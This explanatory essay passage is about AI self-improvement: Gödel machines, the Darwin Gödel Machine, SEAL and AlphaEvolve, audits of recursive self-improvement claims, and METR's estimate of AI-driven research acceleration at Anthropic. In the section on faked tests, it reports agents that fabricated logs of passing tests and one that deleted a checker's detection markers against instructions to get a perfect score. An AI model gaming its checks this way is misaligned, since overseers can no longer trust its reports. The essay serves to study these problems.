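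The ARC games cannot measure learning over months. The foundation designed each one to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, and in the standard setup a model's notes last for only one game. To test lasting memory, researchers would teach a system something in January, give it months of unrelated work, and check in June whether it could still use the lesson without a reminder. They would also have to check that old skills had survived and that earlier lessons had made later ones easier. An agent with well-kept files might pass much of such a test with frozen weights.

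That possibility also matters for safety testing. If a developer examines a frozen model in January, its weights will be the same in July, but an agent built on it may by then have six months of notes and scripts that nobody has examined.

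## Experiments with systems that rewrite themselves

An agent that saves a script for later has changed its own tools. Programmers can go further and let it edit the program that runs it, including how it opens files, how often it retries and how it checks its work. Many such edits will do nothing or make the agent worse, so the system needs a way to decide which ones to keep. Ideally, it would have a proof that each edit helps.

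### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical design for a system that can rewrite itself. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary, possibly poor, program for dealing with its surroundings. It also has a description of itself, a goal and a proof searcher.

The description is a list of axioms, the statements the machine may reason from. They cover how each instruction changes its memory, what its own starting code is, and what its designers know about its environment. A machine can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, and Schmidhuber points out that a program can print its own code. Another axiom states the goal by defining a number called utility, which in the standard version is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime. Time spent searching for proofs counts against utility.

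The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of one statement:

utility of switching to the replacement now > utility of keeping the present code

Once it has such a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

This condition is stricter than it seems because keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes any better replacement that the searcher might find later. A machine that proves the statement has therefore proved that it should not wait for a better rewrite. The proof also covers the effect on later rewrites, because they influence future reward.

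Some of these proofs would be easy. If the machine can make part of its proof searcher run twice as fast, it only has to show that the change will save more time than it takes, which it can do without calculating either utility exactly. But Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will have to pass up some changes that would have helped. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, since people could not prove the value of those changes either.

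The time the search takes is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out small programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If the programs are written in a language of ten instructions, one that is 20 instructions long gets 1/10²⁰ of the search time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the whole search could take about 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher is efficient only up to a constant factor, which in this example is about 10²⁰.

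Nobody could write down the axioms needed to prove that a change would improve a modern AI agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives a new tool for running tests. The effect of this seemingly helpful tool depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof that the tool helps would need a theorem about how it affects a model with billions of weights, as well as axioms about the tasks the agent will meet.

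### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the idea of a program that edits itself but replaces the proof with an exam. It begins with one coding agent, a Python program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with frozen weights. The agent has two tools. One runs commands, and the other displays or overwrites whole files. Each round then has four steps:

1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
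2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

Testing takes a lot of compute, so each new agent starts with 10 tasks, and only the most promising go on to as many as 200. The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones. In one run, the line that led to the best agent twice produced a version that scored below its parent, so a rule of keeping only improvements would have ended that line.

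After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in open-source Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run used Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. The search had chosen the winner by its score on those 50 tasks, and a winning score is usually inflated a little by luck.

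The useful edits were ordinary software engineering. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a single string. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such edits would help with other models and benchmarks:

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
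| Same agents, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Same agents, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains carried over in every case, so the system had not merely adapted to one set of tasks. But their size varied a great deal. The same code raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 40.5 points and o3-mini's by 10.

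Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one comparison, only the starting agent, not its improved successors, made edits. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, there was no archive, so each edit built on the latest version that still worked, and a bad edit made the next improvement harder. The full system scored higher than both on both benchmarks.

Much of the system never changed. Claude's weights stayed frozen, so everything the system gained came from making better use of the same model. People had chosen the benchmarks, and the agents could not edit the outer program that picked parents and ran the archive. That program has the same role as the fixed learning rule in the counter game.

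### Faked tests and deleted markers

Testing also brings a problem that a valid proof would avoid. Sakana AI, which built the system with the University of British Columbia, describes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* agents that faked the use of their tools. One agent wrote a log that looked like the output of a set of passing tests it had never run. It later read the log and treated the tests as passed.

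The researchers then tried to make the agents more honest about their tool use. They lowered an agent's score whenever a checking program detected invented tool use, and many of the resulting edits reduced the problem. But one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program relied on, although the researchers had instructed it not to. They caught this because the archive records every edit. All the agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and did no damage outside them.

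A Gödel machine with true axioms could not have accepted a faked log as real. But it too would have deleted the markers if its axioms had defined success as a high score from the checking program. Requiring proof protects a system from bad evidence, but it doesn't prevent the problem that worried Wiener, a badly chosen goal.

### Systems that change their training

While the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code around a model, SEAL, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced in 2025, changes the model's weights. The model reads a passage and writes study notes, such as facts that follow from the text. A standard procedure trains the model on these notes, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop rewards notes that lead to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

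With this method the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. People had set the training procedure, the questions and the reward in advance. SEAL also showed catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material makes a model worse at what it learned earlier.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) applies a related idea to the first and largest stage of training. A model starts with a fixed amount of human text, generates more text, and trains on both, without copying from a model already trained to follow instructions.

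AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs that people give it. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the better versions become the starting point for more changes. One of these programs was part of the software used to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

This is a real loop, since a Gemini model helped make later Gemini models cheaper to train. But people chose the program, wrote the test and decided to use the result. A 1% saving also does not make the next model better at finding another one. In Good's terms, AlphaEvolve produced a first gain but gave no estimate of *r*, the size of each further gain relative to the one before.

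### Successors that change more of the loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its benchmark testing the same skills that self-modification requires, which *Hyperagents* (2026) calls a limiting assumption. The assumption is reasonable for coding, because editing an agent is a coding task. It would fail for an agent that graded essays, since improving at grading would not make it better at rewriting Python.

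A *hyperagent* combines the program that does the task and the program that makes improvements into a single program, and it can edit both parts. For instance, it might change how it decides what to try next. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later paper on self-improving systems, credits this approach with gains in more than one field.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* chooses parents by estimating each agent's promise from the scores of its descendants, since an agent that scores well may still produce poor offspring. The system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot and took less time. However, the researchers had improved the outer program themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another system, Live-SWE-Agent, edits its tools while working on a task, without a separate period of evolution.

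The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes furthest, because its agents and their graders change together. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) explains this design as a response to earlier systems, which assume that one test will remain a good measure however much the agent improves.

### What changes, and who checks

Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them in two ways. One is by what the system improves:

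| What improves | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use, including its tools and code | 393 | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Its weights, through training on its own output | 340 | SEAL |
| The tests or judges that define "better" | 318 | Red Queen Gödel Machine, in part |
| AI research itself | 139 | AlphaEvolve |

The remaining 60 papers are about theory, limits and safety. The examples fit the rows only roughly, because one system can belong in several. The survey itself discusses the Red Queen Gödel Machine in the first row, because that system changes its agents as well as their graders.

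The other way to sort the papers is by how much people oversee the changes. People may approve every change, or they may use an automatic test to accept or reject changes and then audit the outcome. In a closed loop, nobody reviews the changes. Nearly all the papers are in the middle group, including those on the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose builders reviewed its edits. Closed loops are rare in every area, and rarest in the automation of AI research. Chen, Wang and Qu consider closed loops most consequential where a system also rewrites its own definition of success.

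Chen, Wang and Qu use this to separate *bounded self-refinement*, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from *open-ended recursive self-improvement*, in which the test or the improvement process also changes and nothing outside stays fixed. Almost everything they found is bounded. They also report that self-improvement works best where a machine can check the answer reliably, as in mathematics and code. On one benchmark, procedures that people wrote for agents raised success by 16.2 points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference.

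A reliable test is not always enough to keep a model improving. In one experiment the survey describes, a model trained repeatedly on coding problems with a pass-or-fail check. Its success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

The survey is more useful as an overview of the field than for its paper counts. It sorted papers mainly by keywords in their titles and abstracts, and about one in seven of the 379 papers added in a second search were off topic.

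Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use an older three-level scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. The levels are roughly self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the last.

### What 90 papers measured

Many researchers now say that their systems improve recursively. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines the evidence they offer. A search for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to 17 October 2026, found 173 papers, 106 of which had appeared since 1 September. Of the 173, 114 reported running and evaluating a self-improving system, and 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

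Different claims about a self-rewriting system need different evidence. To show that the final system is better than the first, researchers must test both on tasks that were not used to choose the winner. To show that the process works reliably, they must rerun the whole process from the start. To show that the system has become better at making improvements, they need a *swap test*, in which an earlier and a later version of the improver each work on the same starting system with the same budget.

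Separate test tasks are needed because a useless edit can score well by luck. Suppose a system scores 99 useless edits and accepts any that beats the best score so far. If the scores vary randomly and independently, it will accept about four edits on average, and its reported score will rise by about 2.5 times the typical random error. If that error is 4 points, the score will rise by 10 points without any real improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's smaller gain on the full Polyglot benchmark is what one would expect if some of its gain during the search came from this kind of luck.

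The swap test also helps distinguish a better improver from a system that is easier to improve. Suppose an early improver adds 10 points to one system, and a later improver adds 80 points to another. The later one looks eight times as good, but the second system may have been easier to improve. In an ordinary run, the improver and the system it works on change together, so even a very long record may not be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

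| Evidence | Papers that supplied it |
|---|---|
| Final system tested on tasks not used for selection | 54 of 90 |
| Comparison with another method on an equal budget | 33 of 90 |
| Whole process run at least twice and tested each time | 20 of 90 |
| Swap test with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claimed a better improver |

Most of those 26 papers did report a related comparison, which usually favoured the new system. Seven compared a run in which the improver could change with one in which it could not, as Zhang and colleagues had done for the Darwin Gödel Machine. That comparison shows whether letting the improver change leads to better results over a whole run, but not whether a later improver is better than an earlier one, because the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different systems.

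In three of the four swap tests the later improver did better, and in the fourth the result was mixed. MetaRSI, one of the three, gave identical copies of a system to its original improver and its updated improver. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. AIDE², another system, describes its own comparison as inconclusive.

When the judge also changes, a rising score may be misleading, because the new judge may just be more lenient. The Red Queen Gödel Machine guards against this by checking each new judge against fixed results or human labels. The audit found 14 systems that changed their own judge or tests, and 8 of them reported no such outside reference.

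One weakness of the audit is that an AI assistant made the first classification of every paper. A person independently classified 30 of them, and when the two disagreed, a third reader nearly always sided with the person. Among the papers in that sample that called their work recursive self-improvement, only 45% had used separate test tasks and 14% had repeated the process, so the table probably overstates how common these practices are. The count of swap tests is more reliable because an independent coder checked every paper that claimed a better improver.

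### Recursive gain

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, offers a criterion for the same question. A system shows *recursive gain* if it meets two conditions. It must help to produce its successor, so that changing some part of it would change how the successor comes about. The successor must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. For an improvement of size *q*, the first option is:

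work the successor needs for *q* < work its producer needed for *q*

Sunehag measures *q* from each system's own starting point, because otherwise the successor would have an unfair advantage. An agent that scores 45% will reach 50% more easily than one that scores 20%, because it has much less far to go. Recursive self-improvement requires gains measured this way in every generation of a chain, with the same evaluator and the same way of counting work.

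A system cannot keep making improvements of the same size in fewer and fewer steps forever. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps and each later one takes at least one step fewer than the one before, there can be at most 999 later improvements. After that, the rate of improvement can rise only if the improvements get bigger.

A system can meet the criterion without being intelligent. One of Sunehag's examples is a program that looks up words in an unsorted catalogue. Each search divides the entries into groups and keeps the groups, so over a limited series of requests, each search takes less work than the one before.

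The Darwin Gödel Machine meets the first condition because each parent agent uses its own tools to write its successor's new code. Results were worse when the starting agent did all the editing. The fixed outer program does not count against it, since Sunehag requires a fixed evaluator and outer system for the comparison to be meaningful.

The second condition is harder to judge. We would need to know how much computing the 20% agent used to gain, say, five points, and how much the 50% agent would need to gain five more. We would also have to decide whether those improvements are comparable, because the tasks still unsolved at 50% are probably harder. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. The run in which only the starting agent made edits supports this plausible assumption, but the evidence comes from comparing two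 whole runs rather than two generations of agents.

Some of the higher score may also come from doing more work on each task. The evolved agent makes several attempts and picks one, which takes more computing than a single attempt. Sunehag calls success achieved through more work *grind*, and uses *grasp* for how much a system can achieve with a given amount of work. An agent that gains mostly through grind gets better results, but its next improvement may take more work than the last.

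I would therefore call the Darwin Gödel Machine a clear case of self-improvement and a promising but unproven case of recursive self-improvement. MetaRSI's swap test is stronger evidence that an improver can improve. However, the test covers only one update and both improvers started from the same system, while Sunehag's criterion requires each generation to improve on itself.

Progress can speed up even when no system meets the criterion. Sunehag notes that if human effort limits the pace of development, agents that take over the coding can bring the next improvement sooner, even if that improvement takes more total computation than the last one.

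## AI improving AI inside the companies that build it

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Agents write code, run experiments and monitor training, and people decide what to do with the results. This can speed up progress without any program rewriting itself. Progress may speed up once and then continue at a steady pace, or each gain may bring the next one sooner, as I. J. Good expected in 1965.

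### Good's argument, step by step

Good's argument takes up only a few lines. With its unstated step written in, it goes like this:

1. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine could design a better one in turn, and the gains would not shrink from one generation to the next.
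5. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, and Good left out its second half, that the gains don't shrink. In the passage Walsh (2016) quotes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Good goes straight from machines that design better machines to "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Walsh points out that if the gains do shrink, a system could improve itself infinitely many times without becoming much more intelligent.

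Even if each gain is as large as the last, the result need not be an explosion in the strict sense. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays the same, from hyperbolic growth, in which the rate rises as the quantity grows. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years. But if the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, which is physically impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect some obstacle to slow the growth long before then, but nobody knows at what level.

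### The bootstrap fallacy and the speech recogniser

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many AI researchers used to think unlimited self-improvement was impossible and called the belief in it the "bootstrap fallacy". They could point to decades of failures, such as Eurisko and its predecessor AM, which seemed to work well at first but then stopped making progress. Animals, too, learn only up to a ceiling, and no chimpanzee will ever build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee. There was also a theoretical reason to expect a ceiling, since strong assumptions about what a system will find help it learn quickly but limit what it can learn.

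Hall considered these arguments and disagreed. Evolution is also a kind of search, and by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall's favourite counterexample is science. Every scientist has a limited memory and eventually dies, but the scientific community keeps learning and shows no sign of reaching an upper bound. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a machine that works like a whole scientific community.

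This is a good reply to the claim that improvement must stop, but it does not show that improvement speeds up. Science has grown partly because societies kept adding scientists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

Walsh's main objection is that people who expect runaway growth confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not made them any better at designing neural networks, which people still had to do, with difficulty. People also find it far easier to improve at a particular task than to improve at learning in general. Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway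 growth would follow.

Roman Yampolskiy replied to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), arguing that a machine that matches people in every field will also match them in AI research, and so will be able to improve AI. This answers the example of the speech recogniser, which was narrow, but not the objection about diminishing returns, because even an excellent researcher can work in a field where discoveries keep getting harder.

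### What OpenAI's agents finish

AI did hardly any AI research in 2016, so nobody could measure how well it did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The agents' success rate varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model's weights, but failed at 75% of tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

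Agents with a 46% success rate save researchers less than 46% of their time, because someone has to check which results are wrong. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks of three hours each and spend half an hour checking each result. At a 23% success rate, the agents do 69 hours of useful work and the checking takes 50 hours, so the researchers save 19 hours. At 46%, the agents do 138 hours of useful work and the checking still takes 50, so the researchers save 88 hours. In this example, doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved.

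The percentages also depend on which tasks the researchers choose to hand over. A rise from 23% to 46% understates the progress if researchers give the agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned to pick tasks that suit an agent. Usage is a separate sign of the agents' value. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000.

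### Anthropic's essay

Anthropic published its own figures earlier in 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Favaro and Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, a stricter definition than most. Neither company has yet achieved recursive self-improvement by that definition.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the essay reports that the number of lines of code each engineer merged into the company's shared software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote 80% of this code.

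An eightfold increase in lines of code does not mean an equal increase in progress, because agents may write longer code than people would, and engineers do more than write code. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, even instant coding can only double what the engineer gets done.

The essay's other measure, which is closer to research itself, compares decisions that Claude and human researchers made during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. These are single decisions, though, and a research project requires a long series of them, including the decision to give up.

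A study that Salvaggio describes tested AI agents on whole research projects. It gave them the research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, and had the papers' human researchers grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but did not change course when an approach was plainly failing. The study dates from the summer, before OpenAI released GPT-6, so it may already underrate the best agents.

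### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures describe work that goes into the models, but they don't show whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, addresses that question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but took no payment for the report, although Salvaggio calls it "commissioned by Anthropic".

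METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models climbed this index before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, and dated them by the day when most employees could start using them. The answer depends heavily on the method:

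| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 therefore better reflects how uncertain the estimate is. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

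Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, without a lasting change of pace. That argument is much harder to defend once the unreleased internal models are included.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

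Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack emoji polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for computing time and may still fail.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two figures fit together. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The reasoning runs backwards from the doubled pace:

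- A model's capability comes from both its algorithms and the computing that goes into training it. If the computing grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up the researchers by a factor of *k* speeds up discovery only by the square root of *k*. The researchers therefore have to work four to nine times as fast.
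- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

Ten is close to 12, but the match only weakly supports either number. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and people tend to overestimate how much their tools help them.

The second step of Cotra's argument holds the computing for experiments fixed, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that it stayed fixed. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more computing to test them. Tadepalli uses this formula:

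software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

If AI quadruples the labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If the company also quadruples its computing for experiments, progress speeds up fourfold. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra computing is included. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because most research computing goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

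### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot resolve this dispute because they cannot see much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason is that the details could help other developers go faster. METR controlled its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

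Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important conclusions but among the hardest to check because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Besides the redactions, there was another gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. Its public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that METR used the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

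### When a loop sustains itself

A doubled pace is not yet Good's explosion. Suppose a model becomes 1% better, and the better model helps researchers find a further improvement of 0.4%. That improvement leads to another of 0.16%, then one of 0.064%, and so on:

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67%

The loop has added two thirds to the original gain, and further rounds add almost nothing. Suppose instead that each 1% gain produces a further 1.2% gain. Each round is then larger than the last: 1%, 1.2%, 1.44%, 1.73% and so on. After ten rounds the total is about 26%.

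The 0.4 and the 1.2 are values of *r*, the number that Good's argument needs and does not supply. Cunningham and colleagues break it down into parts that somebody could measure. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return on a full round is the product of the three:

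*r* = (capability from algorithms) × (research effort from capability) × (algorithms from research effort)

The last link accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If *r* is above 1, there is *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no more people or chips. If *r* is below 1, the company has to keep adding them to maintain its pace.

Cunningham and colleagues then set the last link at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort that went into research had both roughly tripled each year. They put the first at about 6.5, on a scale based on the ECI. They had almost no data on the middle link, so they calculated how strong it would have to be to meet the condition, which was 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more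 than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

The real figure was probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold speed-up. Spread over 16 points, that is a compounding gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which makes *r* roughly 0.6 (6.5 × 0.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet self-sustaining.

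They describe this as a rough calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, which would make the true *r* lower still. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the return has been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper came out in September, before METR published the twelvefold figure. That figure comes from an emoji poll about a newer model, so it cannot simply replace the four in this calculation, but it does suggest that the return is still rising.

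METR's doubling is compatible with a loop on either side of the threshold. Suppose that people and new chips contribute a gain of 1% every month, and that each month's total gain adds half its size to the next month's gain. The monthly gains are then 1%, 1.5%, 1.75% and 1.88%, and they level off at 2%, twice the starting pace. If each month's gain instead adds 1.2 times its size, the gains are 1%, 2.2%, 3.64% and 5.37%, and they keep rising without limit. A single measurement of "about twice as fast" could come from either series. To tell them apart, METR would have to measure again and see whether the pace was still rising faster than growth in staff and computing could explain.

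Better data would help too. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. Such a trial would be the closest equivalent inside a company to the swap tests that researchers run on self-rewriting agents.

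### Spurts, and gains that stay narrow

Even a loop with *r* above 1 can slow down, because *r* can change. One reason is that AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and they think spurts are likely. A process may also be close to a natural limit. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, improvements can at most double its speed.

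The gains may also be confined to certain kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at making training more efficient while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm improved at an ordinary pace. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, in work where a machine can check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics.

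OpenAI's figures only partly fit this picture. Inference code is software, and one can test whether it runs, yet the agents usually failed at it. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it is evidence of narrow acceleration but little evidence for or against the broad kind. Narrow acceleration could still lead to broad acceleration. A narrow system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn from very few examples and update their weights while in use, which would help with almost everything.

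### What the "self" is

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent edits a copy of its own code, so it is fairly clear what is improving itself. This is much less clear in a company, where Claude writes code and runs experiments that help people train a different model, on chips that other companies designed and made. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is supposed to be.

Any improvement loop needs a signal of what counts as better, and an automatic signal replaces somebody's judgement. Code and mathematics have good signals, and Salvaggio credits much of the recent progress to training on answers that a machine can check. This progress doesn't show that models are advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves, such as recognising that a line of research has failed. Salvaggio also points out that a company's agents are mostly copies of one model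 with the same training, so they may converge on the same ideas if left to themselves.

People usually reply that the process matters more than any single program. Genewein and colleagues write that recursive improvement can take many forms, of which fully automated research is the most powerful. A model that prepares better training data for its successor contributes to this improvement without changing its own weights. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it inconsistently, and instead ask how much each gain helps produce the next. Hall's example of science supports this focus on the process, since science advances without any scientist becoming cleverer.

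This answer seems right about speed, because a loop with *r* above 1 accelerates whether it runs through one program or through a thousand people and machines. Salvaggio's question matters more to whether AI will keep improving without people. If researchers still choose the projects and approve each training run, they can halt the loop, although faster rounds give them less time to notice a reason to stop it.

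How much of the acceleration is attributed to AI also depends on where one draws the boundary. Tadepalli counts extra computing for experiments as a rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. But if the company bought that computing because AI had made more experiments worth running, it could equally count as part of AI's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues include a wider loop, in which better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips. That loop depends on customers, investors and the neighbours of data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

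## Machines that obtain their own energy, money and computing

People supply the chips, electricity and money behind AI companies' models, and they could stop. The question of whether this dependence offers much protection is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, whose prediction Wiener later took seriously, argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a June 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that people were creating their own successors.

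Butler worried about the increasing "self-regulating, self-acting power" he saw people giving machines, not about how well machines did any particular task. He wrote that this power would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". A steam engine's governor, which lets in less steam when the engine runs too fast, is a simple example of such power.

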